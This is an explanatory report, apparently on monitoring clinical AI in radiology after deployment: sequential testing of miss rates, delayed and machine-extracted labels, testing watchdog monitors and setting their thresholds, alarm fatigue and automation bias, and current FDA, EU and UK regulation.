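Under both performance tests, the model also passes unless there is strong evidence of a problem, which a small audit rarely provides. With 300 re-reads, a test at the 5% level would fail to detect a doubling of the miss rate from 0.5% to 1% about four times in five. For software that acts alone, it seems safer to require evidence that the miss rate is below the limit. A hospital that had done too few re-reads could not pass under that rule.

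### Testing every day without piling up false alarms

The sample sizes above assume that the hospital looks at the results once, at the end. A hospital would want to check sooner than 320 days, but if it ran a separate test at the 5% level every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 46% (1 − 0.95¹²).

*Anytime-valid* methods solve this by limiting the chance of a false alarm over the whole test. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that the methods' results hold no matter how often an analyst checks the data or why the test stops. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) builds such a test as a series of bets.

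A gambler starts with £1 and bets that the miss rate has risen from 0.5% to 1%. Each miss doubles the money, because misses are twice as likely at the higher rate. Each correct result multiplies it by 0.99/0.995, a loss of about half a percent. If the true rate is still 0.5%, the game is fair:

0.005 × 2 + 0.995 × (0.99 ÷ 0.995) = 1

In a fair game, the chance of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays. The hospital can therefore check the total every evening and raise an alarm at £20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the rate is 1% from the start, the alarm takes roughly 1,700 re-reads on average, about as many as the single test. If the rate is 2%, it takes about 370. The hospital doesn't have to decide in advance how large a rise to look for.

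A long good record delays the alarm. After a year of five re-reads a day at a rate of 0.5%, the gambler typically has about 6p left and must first win back the losses. If the rate then doubled, the alarm would take more than 3,000 re-reads to sound. A CUSUM chart avoids this delay by never letting its score fall below zero, but it has no lifetime guarantee against false alarms and will eventually raise one. One compromise is to restart the bet each year and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm per year.

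Zhang and colleagues combine an anytime-valid test with cheap labels from a second model:

Estimated error rate = machine-judged rate on unread cases + (true rate − machine-judged rate, both on re-read cases)

Suppose a second model disputes 4% of 3,000 unread "normal" reports. Among 300 reports that experts re-read, it disputes 13 (4.33%), and the experts find 2 real misses (0.67%). The estimated miss rate is 4% + (0.67% − 4.33%), or about 0.33%. The term in brackets corrects for the second model's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if that model is poor, though a poor model will do little to reduce the number of reports experts need to re-read.

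A test of this method used everyday photographs with slowly increasing noise, with one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. The error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the true labels alone did so at about step 800. A monitor without true labels never raised an alarm. The combined method therefore needed only about 5% fewer true labels. The settings also allowed a total false-alarm risk of 25%, which a hospital would probably find too high, and a stricter setting would delay every alarm.

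### Late labels and labels from a machine

Some errors become apparent only from the patient's later outcomes. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* bases its assumed sensitivity on outcomes 39 months after the mammogram. If a supplier updated its product every six months, it would release six newer versions before the hospital had full results for the first.

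Early results help only if the hospital compares patients over equal follow-up periods. Patients screened in January have had more time to develop symptoms than those screened in June, so counting all known misses would make the June software look better. A fairer comparison counts only the misses that emerged within a fixed period, such as six months, after each patient's screening. This count is still incomplete because slow-growing cancers take longer to appear.

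Reports on later scans are a faster source, and language models can now read them in bulk. *Who labels best?*, a study of CT reports on blood clots in the lungs, notes that such models can interpret varied phrasing, uncertainty and negation, which hand-written rules often handle poorly. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* reports that the labels such rules extracted for the NIH chest X-ray collection were significantly less accurate than first claimed.

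When misses are rare, small extraction errors can greatly distort the measured miss rate. Suppose 50 of 10,000 cleared patients had missed disease, and a language model finds 95% of these in later reports but wrongly finds disease in 1% of the other patients. It would list about 147 misses, about 100 of them false, and the apparent miss rate would be 1.5% instead of 0.5%. A new report template could raise that 1% error rate, which would look just like a failing X-ray product. Experts should check a sample of both positive and negative extracted labels. The correction that Zhang and colleagues use would apply here too.

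### When the AI prevents the event it predicted

A model that predicts deterioration is meant to prompt treatment. If the treatment works, the patient doesn't deteriorate, and the prediction looks like a false alarm in the records. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts readmission. Clinicians book early follow-up for high-risk patients, which may keep them out of hospital.

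The effect is easy to underestimate. In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100, and treatment prevents deterioration in 60 of the 80.

| | Without treatment | As recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
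| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 10% |
| Unflagged patients who stay well | 97.5% | 97.5% |

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated extra treatment for patients flagged by a published model that predicts deterioration. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's apparent AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the model had not changed. A value below 0.5 means that high-scoring patients had fewer events than low-scoring ones, here because treatment had prevented them. In a separate simulation of a million patients, raising the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points biased the recorded sensitivity by about 40% and the positive predictive value by about 65%, relative to their true values.

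A hospital that believed such figures might abandon or retrain a model that was saving lives. Retraining can itself do harm. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) describes a simulation, based on 130,000 critical care admissions, in which a mortality model's specificity fell by 9% to 39% after retraining.

Leaving out the treated patients doesn't solve the problem. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, explain that the untreated patients are mostly those with low predicted risk, and that clinicians' trust in the model changes over time. Ignoring these effects can increase false alarms, and too much trust in the model can delay detection of a real decline.

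The most direct remedy is to withhold the model's output for a few randomly chosen patients and record their outcomes. Those patients may lose care that would have helped, which becomes harder to justify once clinicians rely on the model. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many events the treatment prevented and add them back. In the table, adding back 60 events among 200 flagged patients raises the positive predictive value from 10% to its true 40%.

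The correction recovered the true values in every simulated scenario, but in practice it needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works. If the hospital believed treatment had prevented 40 events instead of 60, it would calculate a positive predictive value of 30% and a sensitivity of 75%. Nobody can fully test such an estimate, because sicker patients may be more likely to get the treatment for reasons missing from the records.

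Ansari and colleagues derive the unchanged last row of the table by assuming that the model affects care only through its alerts. Software that clears normal X-rays breaks this assumption, because a "normal" report can persuade a doctor to stop looking. If the patient then never has a CT scan, a missed nodule may stay out of the records for years, and a hospital that counts later diagnoses would underestimate its miss rate. An expert who re-reads the original X-ray can find the nodule even if nobody followed the patient up.

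## Testing the monitor, setting its threshold and answering its alarms

Before patients depend on a monitor, a hospital has to test how many of the primary model's errors the monitor would catch and whether anyone would act on an alarm in time. Re-reading a sample of cases isn't enough, because it only shows how often the primary model is wrong.

### Tests before anyone relies on the monitor

The easiest test is to replay a past incident. Engineers run the stored cases through the primary model and the monitor in the order they arrived, and note when the alarm sounds. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) describes a suitable incident from breast screening, in which the share of women the AI would recall for further tests roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment. A monitor that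 tracks the recall rate but misses a change that large is too insensitive to be useful.

Replaying past incidents tests the monitor only on failures that somebody noticed. A supplier that has seen those incidents can also tune the monitor to them, so the hospital should withhold a few from the supplier.

To test a monitor on failures that have not happened yet, engineers inject faults into cases that the primary model gets right, such as by blurring them, brightening them or changing their units. Guérin and colleagues did this kind of test with everyday photographs. Engineers also have to run the primary model on the altered cases, because many of its answers will still be right. Suppose the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 blurred images, and the monitor flags 600 of the images, including 80 of those 100. The monitor has detected 60% of the blurred images and 80% of the model's errors. If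 its job is to catch errors, the other 520 flags are false alarms.

Injected faults mostly produce strange images, and the AI's confident errors on ordinary images are hard to simulate. The monitor therefore also has to run during live care, with clinicians still reading every case. Its alarms stay hidden from everyone because radiologists who saw one would look harder at that image and find more errors there, which would make the monitor look better than it is.

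*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes a silent audit of this kind for software that detects a collapsed lung. Staff compare the hidden results with the radiologists' reports, and experts settle the disagreements. The audit then measures the share of all confirmed cases that the software found but the report missed. The equivalent for a monitor is the share of the primary model's confirmed errors that the monitor flagged.

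A silent run takes a long time to measure a monitor's catch rate precisely. If a monitor had flagged 28 of the 31 significant misses in the year-long NHS trial of Annalise CXR, its measured catch rate would be 90%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 98%. That is a good reason to use all three tests rather than wait for a conclusive result from one.

The hospital should repeat the tests after every update to the primary model or the monitor. A threshold chosen for the mistakes of the model's old version may not suit those of the new one. The College's guidance describes a hospital that compared two versions of a tool that measures lung nodules. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of scans, and in about 20% of patients their size measurements differed enough to change the follow-up.

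Norway's health directorate, Helsedirektoratet, suggests checking new versions on a fixed set of test cases. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a similar scheme of regular checks as a practical alternative to a new clinical trial for each update. But a fixed set can't detect changes in new images. After the mammography upgrade, images stored before it would have given the same results, because neither they nor the AI had changed. The hospital therefore needs to test some new images too.

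### What to measure

The most useful figure is the share of clinically important errors that the monitor catches at a fixed alarm rate. Testers need to define "clinically important" before the test starts. In the comparison with clinical reports, ChestLink cleared 426 abnormal images, of which only 15 had clinically significant findings, so a monitor could catch 400 of the 426 and still miss all 15.

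Fixing the alarm rate matters because any monitor can catch more errors by flagging more cases. A supplier's figures may also rest on a threshold chosen using the correct answers for the test cases. For most of their monitors, Guérin and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best balance of catches and false alarms on the test data. This is reasonable for comparing methods but isn't possible in a working hospital. The hospital should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure performance on another.

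Delay includes both the time until the alarm and the time until a person acts on it. For a stream monitor, counting the patients who received a wrong result during the delay is better than counting days. Averages can mislead because staff who usually respond within an hour may still leave one alarm unread over a weekend.

Someone should review silent failures individually as well as count them, because ten unrelated misses call for a different response than ten missed faint nodules in the same part of the lung.

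Results by patient group are the hardest to obtain. If a group makes up a tenth of patients, a year's 31 misses would include about three from that group, too few to estimate a catch rate. False alarms are much more common, so the hospital can compare those between groups sooner, if its records show which group each patient belongs to. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in the US and Europe for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* and heard that ethnicity is often missing from the records.

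### The alarm arithmetic

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 1% of them wrong. Its monitor catches 90% of the errors and flags 5% of the correct cases. Each day, it catches nine of the 10 errors and raises about 50 false alarms. Someone has to review about 59 flagged cases a day, of which roughly one in six or seven is an error.

Moving the threshold changes all these numbers together. The table assumes that the monitor's scores for right and wrong cases follow bell curves of the same width and each review takes five minutes. The last column compares each setting with the one above.

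| Correct cases flagged | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Review time a day | Extra reviews per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.3 | 2.7 | 10 | 1.4 hours | – |
| 2% | 8.1 | 1.9 | 20 | 2.3 hours | 13 |
| 5% | 9.0 | 1.0 | 50 | 4.9 hours | 33 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 99 | 9.0 hours | 100 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 0.2 | 198 | 17.3 hours | 320 |

At the 5% setting, reviews take about 34 hours over a seven-day week, close to a full-time post. Going from 5% to 10% adds 50 reviews a day and catches one more error every two days. Errors are no more common among the extra flagged cases than among all the day's cases. The extra reviews may be worthwhile if the error is a missed brain bleed, but probably not if it is a slightly wrong bone measurement.

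A catch rate of 90% is generous, since Stanford's EMM caught only about a fifth of the missed brain bleeds. The ratio of false alarms to caught errors also depends on the primary model's error rate. If the model were wrong on 0.25% of cases instead of 1%, the same monitor would still raise about 50 false alarms a day but catch only two or three errors.

### Alarm fatigue and false reassurance

The table assumes that the reviewer recognises every error the monitor flags. People who see mostly false alarms start to dismiss alarms or read them late, which is known as alarm fatigue. A reviewer who dismissed one in five true alarms at the 5% setting would correct 7.2 errors a day, compared with 8.1 for a reviewer without alarm fatigue at the 2% setting. The 2% setting could therefore protect more patients, even though it makes the monitor less sensitive.

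There seems to be no reliable figure for how quickly alarm fatigue sets in with monitors of clinical AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 57 studies, describes some clinicians dismissing alerts and others losing trust after seeing errors, even though the system was performing as expected. A hospital can measure the problem among its own reviewers by slipping a few known errors into their queue each month and counting how many they catch.

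False reassurance is the opposite problem: a signal that all is well makes people look less carefully. EMM would have signalled radiologists to be more confident in 138 of the detector's 592 wrong results. A study of ordinary diagnostic AI by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, suggests how much harm such a signal could do. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice from what they believed was a new AI product. The advice was right for the first 10 images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When it was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

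Those readers saw a suggested diagnosis rather than a confidence label, and the simulated product was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Other studies suggest a similar effect, however. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the AI switched on, but their confidence didn't track the AI's accuracy. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* found that trust in the AI was the main reason trainee radiologists changed their confidence without changing their rating.

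An AI tool's disagreement with a clinician can be useful. *Artificial intelligence and radiographer preliminary image evaluation* cites a UK study in which radiographers said they would seek a second opinion if an AI tool disagreed with them. But a false alarm can also lead a clinician to change a right answer to a wrong one. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, including some with false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false marks as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

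Reliance also changes over time. Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year only 12%. As with the rising agreement in the FAMOS study, either learning or complacency could explain the change.

This evidence favours a monitor that shows warnings but never shows "increased confidence". It also favours giving alarms to experienced readers, who record their own reading before they see why the monitor flagged the case. Seeing the reason afterwards still helps them, but it cannot bias that first reading. Under high autonomy, nobody reads the cleared cases, so false reassurance affects managers rather than readers. Managers still need the audit sample, because a month without alarms does not prove that the AI is working well.

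### Answering an alarm

An alarm needs a named recipient, a deadline and someone with the authority to act. The Royal College of Radiologists advises each department to name a person responsible for monitoring, who reports regularly to the clinical director. The College leaves deadlines and thresholds to the hospital. The table shows one possible arrangement, with invented limits.

| Alarm | Who receives it | Deadline | Immediate action |
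|---|---|---|---|
| One case flagged | Duty radiologist | 30 minutes for emergencies, otherwise the same day | Read the case and issue a report |
| Monitor stops responding | Duty radiologist and IT staff | 15 minutes | Keep automatic reports on hold; read cases by hand |
| Alarms double at one scanner | Monitoring lead | Same day | Stop automatic reports from that scanner |
| Audit finds too many misses | Monitoring lead and clinical director | One working day | Suspend automatic reports; re-read recent ones |

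The duty radiologist should be able to suspend the system alone, at any hour. AuntMinnieEurope's *What's the follow-up when radiologists reject AI findings* quotes a speaker who wants an AI governance committee with the power to withdraw a product. A committee is the right body for that decision, but it can't meet overnight. Restarting can wait for the committee, because an unnecessary suspension adds reading time, whereas restarting too early can lead to a missed diagnosis.

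A department can suspend software for some patients and keep using it for others. In a hypothetical case from the College, software that prioritises urgent head scans was not approved for children, and a child with a brain bleed waited hours for a report. The department kept using the software for adults and moved all children's scans to the top of the list.

Some alarms justify a closer check before anyone suspends the AI. The College suggests that a rise in disagreement between the AI and radiologists from 3% to 8% over two audits could trigger a review of the affected cases. That rise could easily be chance if each audit covered 100 cases, with disagreements going from three to eight, but almost certainly wouldn't be if each covered 500.

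The investigation then has to determine whether the fault is in the AI or in the data or connections around it. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (2026) shows a timeline for a single scanner, in which a software update in week 6 led to an alarm in week 7 and a limited rollback in week 8. Rolling back the software doesn't help patients who received results between the update and the rollback. At the NHS trial's rate of 34 cleared images a day, someone would have to re-read about 480 reports from those two weeks.

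The procedure should also cover correcting those reports. At Northwell, a New York health system, experts judge disagreements between the radiologist and the AI, and the hospital adds a correction to the patient's report if necessary, according to AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*. In the UK, the NHS's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies* tells hospitals to report safety concerns internally, to the developer, and to the medicines and devices regulator through its Yellow Card scheme. The College counts events that almost caused an injury as reportable incidents. A monitor that catches nine errors a day could find many such events, so the procedure should specify which ones staff report individually.

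For each case, the log should record the time, the software versions, the monitor's score and the threshold. For each alarm, it should also record who responded, when, what they found and what they did. Cases that passed need scores too, because without them nobody can work out what a different threshold would have caught. The hospital also has to keep the log long enough to investigate a slow decline in performance, as FAMOS's lost data showed.

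Before service resumes, someone should find and fix the cause, and the repaired system should pass the replay and injected-fault tests, including a test on the incident that stopped it. A short silent run can follow these tests. If nobody finds the cause, it is safer to resume with a radiologist approving each report.

### How hospitals monitor now

Few hospitals are close to monitoring their AI this way. Ten of the 16 radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed in 2024 were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. The researchers had looked for radiologists with an interest in AI, so ordinary departments were probably doing less. The usual method was to manually compare the AI's past results with radiologists' reports. Only one radiologist described using software to extract diagnoses from the reports.

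Some departments give radiologists a button to agree or disagree with the AI. One interviewee objected that people tend to click on errors and ignore the normal cases, and another said that extra clicks defeat the purpose of saving time. There was also no agreed definition of an "AI adverse event" and no clear route for reporting one. One radiologist said the supplier had offered no suggestions for monitoring.

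The Mayo Clinic has one of the most detailed published monitoring systems. According to Cook and colleagues, automated emails warn IT staff of technical failures each day, dashboards show usage and drift each week, and every algorithm has an annual review. The system also sends an alert when a new scanner model appears in the data, a simple rule that any hospital could copy.

Even there, one fault took a long time to explain. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck began to fail on some scans, and specialists had to draw the outlines themselves, which raised the median turnaround from 19 minutes to 44. They reported each failure, but the failures looked different, and the team did not see a pattern until the 2024 annual review, when it traced many of them to large images and thin slices from a new type of CT scanner. The monthly failure rate had risen through much of that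 year while the running average stayed below 5%. A separate chart for each scanner would probably have revealed the problem sooner. The team changed its routing rules to keep most such images away from the algorithm and began work on a new model.

Fang and colleagues at Stanford describe current monitoring of radiology AI as retrospective and dependent on radiologists' labels. They tested EMM only on stored scans, so their results do not show how radiologists would respond to its warnings in daily work.

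Geraldine Dean's team at Unilabs, a European diagnostics company that runs 15 AI products in seven countries, studied an agree-or-disagree button on cases where the radiologists and the AI were known to agree every time. The clicks recorded only 70% agreement, so a hospital that relied on the button would have investigated a problem that didn't exist. Balci's *How to Monitor AI in Radiology*, a blog post by a company that sells monitoring software, reports the result from a talk by Dean, who is a clinical AI lead at Unilabs and helped write the College's guidance.

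Her team also used a language model to extract findings from 100,000 cases, each with more than 100 findings. The model took three days, while a human review was still unfinished after 64 days. In a separate test on 1,000 scans for lung clots, the language model's figures were closer to the judgement of four radiologists than the button's were. Montañà Ortiz adds in *Local Practice's Experience Using AI* that Unilabs periodically reassesses each product and decides whether to keep it.

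Most of these methods depend on a radiologist reading the same case, so Mayo's comparisons with reports would not work under high autonomy, though its counts and technical alerts still would. Even when a radiologist does read the case, a high agreement rate can hide serious misses. Respiratory Therapy reports that AI and physicians agreed on 97.8% of more than 32,000 scans for lung clots, yet the AI missed 15% of the confirmed clots.

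No published study appears to show that monitoring a clinical AI changed patient outcomes. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, finds little direct evidence on live monitoring and relies largely on methodological and governance work rather than comparisons of outcomes. Zentefis studied the lung-clot AI itself, not a monitor, and found no change in mortality after the AI was introduced.

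A trial would have to be very large to detect an effect on deaths. If a monitor had caught 28 of the 31 significant misses in the NHS trial, and one in ten would otherwise have been fatal, it would have prevented about three deaths across 63,083 X-rays. A more practical trial would switch on the alarms at different hospitals at different times and measure how long patients with a missed finding wait for the right diagnosis.

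## What regulators require now

As of December 2026, no general rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires an autonomous clinical AI to have a real-time watchdog monitor. All three require manufacturers to report serious incidents, and the EU and the UK also require them to look for problems at regular intervals. Much of the text that deals directly with monitoring AI is guidance or proposals, neither of which is legally binding.

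Incident reporting is a weak protection against silent failures, because someone has to notice an error before anyone can report it.

### United States: binding incident reports, draft advice on monitoring

Under FDA's binding reporting rules, a manufacturer usually has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way likely to cause one if it recurred. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. Physicians' offices have no such duty, although FDA authorised IDx-DR, the autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, for use in primary care.

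The FDA can order a manufacturer to run a surveillance study if a device's failure would probably have serious consequences for patients. It must decide this product by product, so the power does not create a general duty to monitor.

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft labelled "Not for implementation", is the nearest thing to a general standard. It describes what manufacturers should submit when they seek authorisation. If a manufacturer chooses to control a risk by monitoring performance after sale, the draft recommends a written plan for how it will collect data, detect changes in performance and find their causes, correct the device and inform users. A manufacturer that relies on other safeguards does not have to offer a plan, and the draft does not specify real-time checks.

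Other parts of the draft would help a hospital build its own monitor. FDA recommends testing a model against reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs, where the risk justifies it, and analysing results by age, sex, race, ethnicity, site and equipment. It also recommends instructions for checking that a hospital's data suit the device. In one example, a hospital and a manufacturer both have a field called "sex", but one records sex at birth and the other what patients report. A metadata rule would not catch this mismatch, because every value in the field looks valid.

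FDA has been slow to finalize its draft guidance. An earlier FDA priority list put the final version in its second tier. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the list published on 1 October 2026 moved it to the top tier for the next 12 months. FDA does not appear to have issued it since. The final version would not be binding, but manufacturers tend to follow FDA guidance because the agency's reviewers use it.

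FDA's related guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is already final. It explains how a manufacturer can describe future updates in advance so that it doesn't need a new submission for each one. The guidance covers changes the manufacturer makes to its model, but does not protect a hospital when the model stays the same and the patients or scanners change.

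### Conditions on individual devices

FDA can impose stricter duties on a particular type of moderate-risk device through special controls, which are binding on the first product of that type and on later ones like it. FDA still uses this route often. According to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), the agency published final orders for two types of software on 30 November. One type analyses images from a swallowed capsule camera, and its controls address risks including algorithm failure and false positives.

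IDx-DR was the first product in its category, retinal diagnostic software. Its special controls require the manufacturer to:

- measure accuracy in patients, and how much it varies with the camera and the operator;
- train operators to take good photographs;
- plan for component failures that could produce incorrect reports;
- write a protocol that identifies which technical changes could affect safety.

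Those controls do not require anyone to measure accuracy in clinics after the product is sold. The closest feature to a monitor is the product's input check, which withholds a result if the quality of the photographs is too poor.

FDA's conditions for retinal software can reasonably be defended because a patient with a negative result should return for another test in 12 months, which gives the software a second chance to find slowly developing eye disease. A patient whose chest X-ray the software wrongly reports as normal has no scheduled repeat, so the same conditions would be a poor model for autonomous X-ray reporting.

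FDA has required more for two other products. In January 2024, it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps primary care physicians assess suspicious skin lesions, and required the manufacturer to test it further, after it went on sale, in patients poorly represented in the original studies. But that study ends when the company has tested enough patients.

The special controls for insulin pumps that take commands from separate software come closer to a real-time requirement. The pump must keep treatment safe when the connection fails, and the manufacturer must prove that it does. This makes a fallback mandatory for an autonomous system, but the pump only has to detect a lost connection, which is far easier than detecting a wrong diagnosis.

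### Where the 9% figure comes from

One claim in the debate over monitoring is that only 9% of "FDA-registered" AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after sale. The figure comes from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), which covered 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. It reports that 9.0% of them, about 62, "contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance".

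A manufacturer that tracks complaints or re-reads stored cases every year has a surveillance plan, but it might not count towards the 9% because a plan need not include a prospective study. The review also depended on what the approval documents reported. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* quotes researchers who note that FDA also receives information clinicians cannot see, and that missing public evidence does not prove the agency is neglecting oversight.

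The true share of devices with some kind of plan is therefore probably higher than 9%. The share with a working monitor could still be lower, because a study does not have to run continuously or raise alarms. The figure is also weak evidence about high-autonomy devices, since most of the 692 devices assist a clinician.

In the same review, the public documents for 81.6% of the devices did not report study participants' ages, and those for only 46.1% gave detailed performance results. A hospital setting up a monitor to refer patients outside the tested age range to a radiologist often can't find that range in public documents and has to ask the supplier.

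### FDA's requests for ideas

In September 2025, FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists topics from the request such as performance metrics, monitoring tools, data sources and the events that should trigger a reassessment. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* also lists barriers, incentives and patient privacy. FDA said the request did not set regulatory expectations, so it imposes no requirements on manufacturers.

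FDA issued a second request for comments on 18 August 2026, about devices built on generative AI. The agency states that its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October.

The paper is still the clearest sign of how FDA might treat autonomy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes its two-axis scale for risk. One axis is the harm that a wrong output could cause. The other has four steps:

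1. The software gives information without directing anyone.
2. It directs a person to act.
3. It acts under a health professional's supervision.
4. It acts fully autonomously.

The agents planned under ADVOCATE would probably fall on the third or fourth step, depending on how much supervision they have.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes three possible checks after a device is sold: repeating benchmark tests, having clinicians review a sample of cases, and tracking drift. The FDA also asked how a manufacturer should detect that another company has changed the language model its product uses, and how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, hospitals and others.

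The main question is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before authorisation in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Lenz says earlier guidance allowed a similar trade, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. She adds that the proposed controls after sale may need new legal powers. If FDA made the trade without those powers, clinical AI could reach patients with less evidence behind it and no enforceable monitoring afterwards.

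A pilot called TEMPO already tries something similar. Companies in the pilot may collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

More formal guidance may follow. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* quotes Rick Abramson, head of FDA's digital health centre, as saying that the goal is "formal policy guidance". Such guidance would again not be legally binding.

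### European Union: device law now, AI duties from 2028

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires each manufacturer to collect information about its device in use and follow a written surveillance plan, which must include indicators and threshold values for reassessing the device's risks and benefits. For most diagnostic software, the manufacturer must also update a safety report every year or every two years, depending on the risk class. It must report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner if a patient has died, and must also report any statistically significant rise in less serious incidents.

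This is periodic surveillance, and the manufacturer proposes the indicators. The regulation doesn't require an audit sample or a monitor such as Vara's ATMON. A notified body, the independent organisation that certifies a device, may still expect one of these for a particular product if the manufacturer can't adequately control the risk another way.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment, as most diagnostic software does.

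| Duty in the AI Act | Who has it | What it involves | Type of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Manufacturer and hospital | The system records events automatically; both keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Continuous record, with no alarm |
| Human oversight | Manufacturer designs it; hospital assigns trained people | Those people can detect anomalies, override an output and stop the system | Continuing supervision |
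| Monitoring in use | Hospital | It follows the manufacturer's instructions, reports risks and suspends the system if it has reason to think it poses a risk | Continuing, at a frequency the instructions set |
| Post-market monitoring | Manufacturer | It collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan | Periodic or continuous |

The human oversight that the Act requires depends on a system's risk, autonomy and setting, and a clinician does not have to review each case. A product like ChestLink could therefore comply if trained staff can supervise it and switch it off. Those staff need a way to detect anomalies in reports that nobody reads, and a watchdog monitor is one obvious option. The Act also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust, but leaves the choice of method to the manufacturer.

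The hospital's monitoring duty depends heavily on the manufacturer's instructions. If the instructions tell staff only to check that the software is running, a hospital could follow them and never measure a miss rate. The required six months of logs may also be too little to investigate a slow decline that takes a year to notice.

Manufacturers can combine the technical documents required by the EU's AI Act and its medical device law, and add the AI Act's monitoring plan to the one that device law already requires. They still report serious incidents involving patients under device law, while the AI Act's own reporting duty for these products covers breaches of fundamental rights. In June 2025, EU advisory bodies published joint, non-binding guidance on how the laws fit together.

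The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, gives the original date for AI in products such as medical devices as 2 August 2027, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The better-known date of 2 December 2027 is for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and lists its other changes as new prohibitions, clarified scope and simplification.

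The law's transitional rule generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. ChestLink and Vara's software already have CE marks, so an unchanged version of either might avoid the new duties even after August 2028.

The AI Act's overlap with device law has been politically contested. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* calls the deal's outcome for medical devices a "partial compromise", unlike the outcome for machinery. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly. A manufacturer planning for 2028 therefore has a fixed date but is less certain what the final rules will require.

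The Omnibus may also affect monitors themselves. An AI monitor could count as a safety component of the device it watches, because its failure could let wrong reports through. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* says the amendments changed the definition of a safety component and advises manufacturers to recheck their classifications. A hospital that builds its own monitor should also check the monitor's classification before connecting it to live reports.

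### United Kingdom: a human report for every X-ray

British radiation law blocks fully autonomous reporting of X-rays and CT scans. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require hospitals to ensure that each exposure has a recorded clinical evaluation, made by a person with suitable training and the employer's authorisation. Software can't hold that role, so a human still has to sign the report.

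The rule is binding and applies to every case, so in practice it is stronger than any monitoring duty in the other two jurisdictions. But it doesn't specify how carefully the person must review each case. A radiologist who quickly signs a long list of AI-written "normal" reports would add less protection than one who reads each image first.

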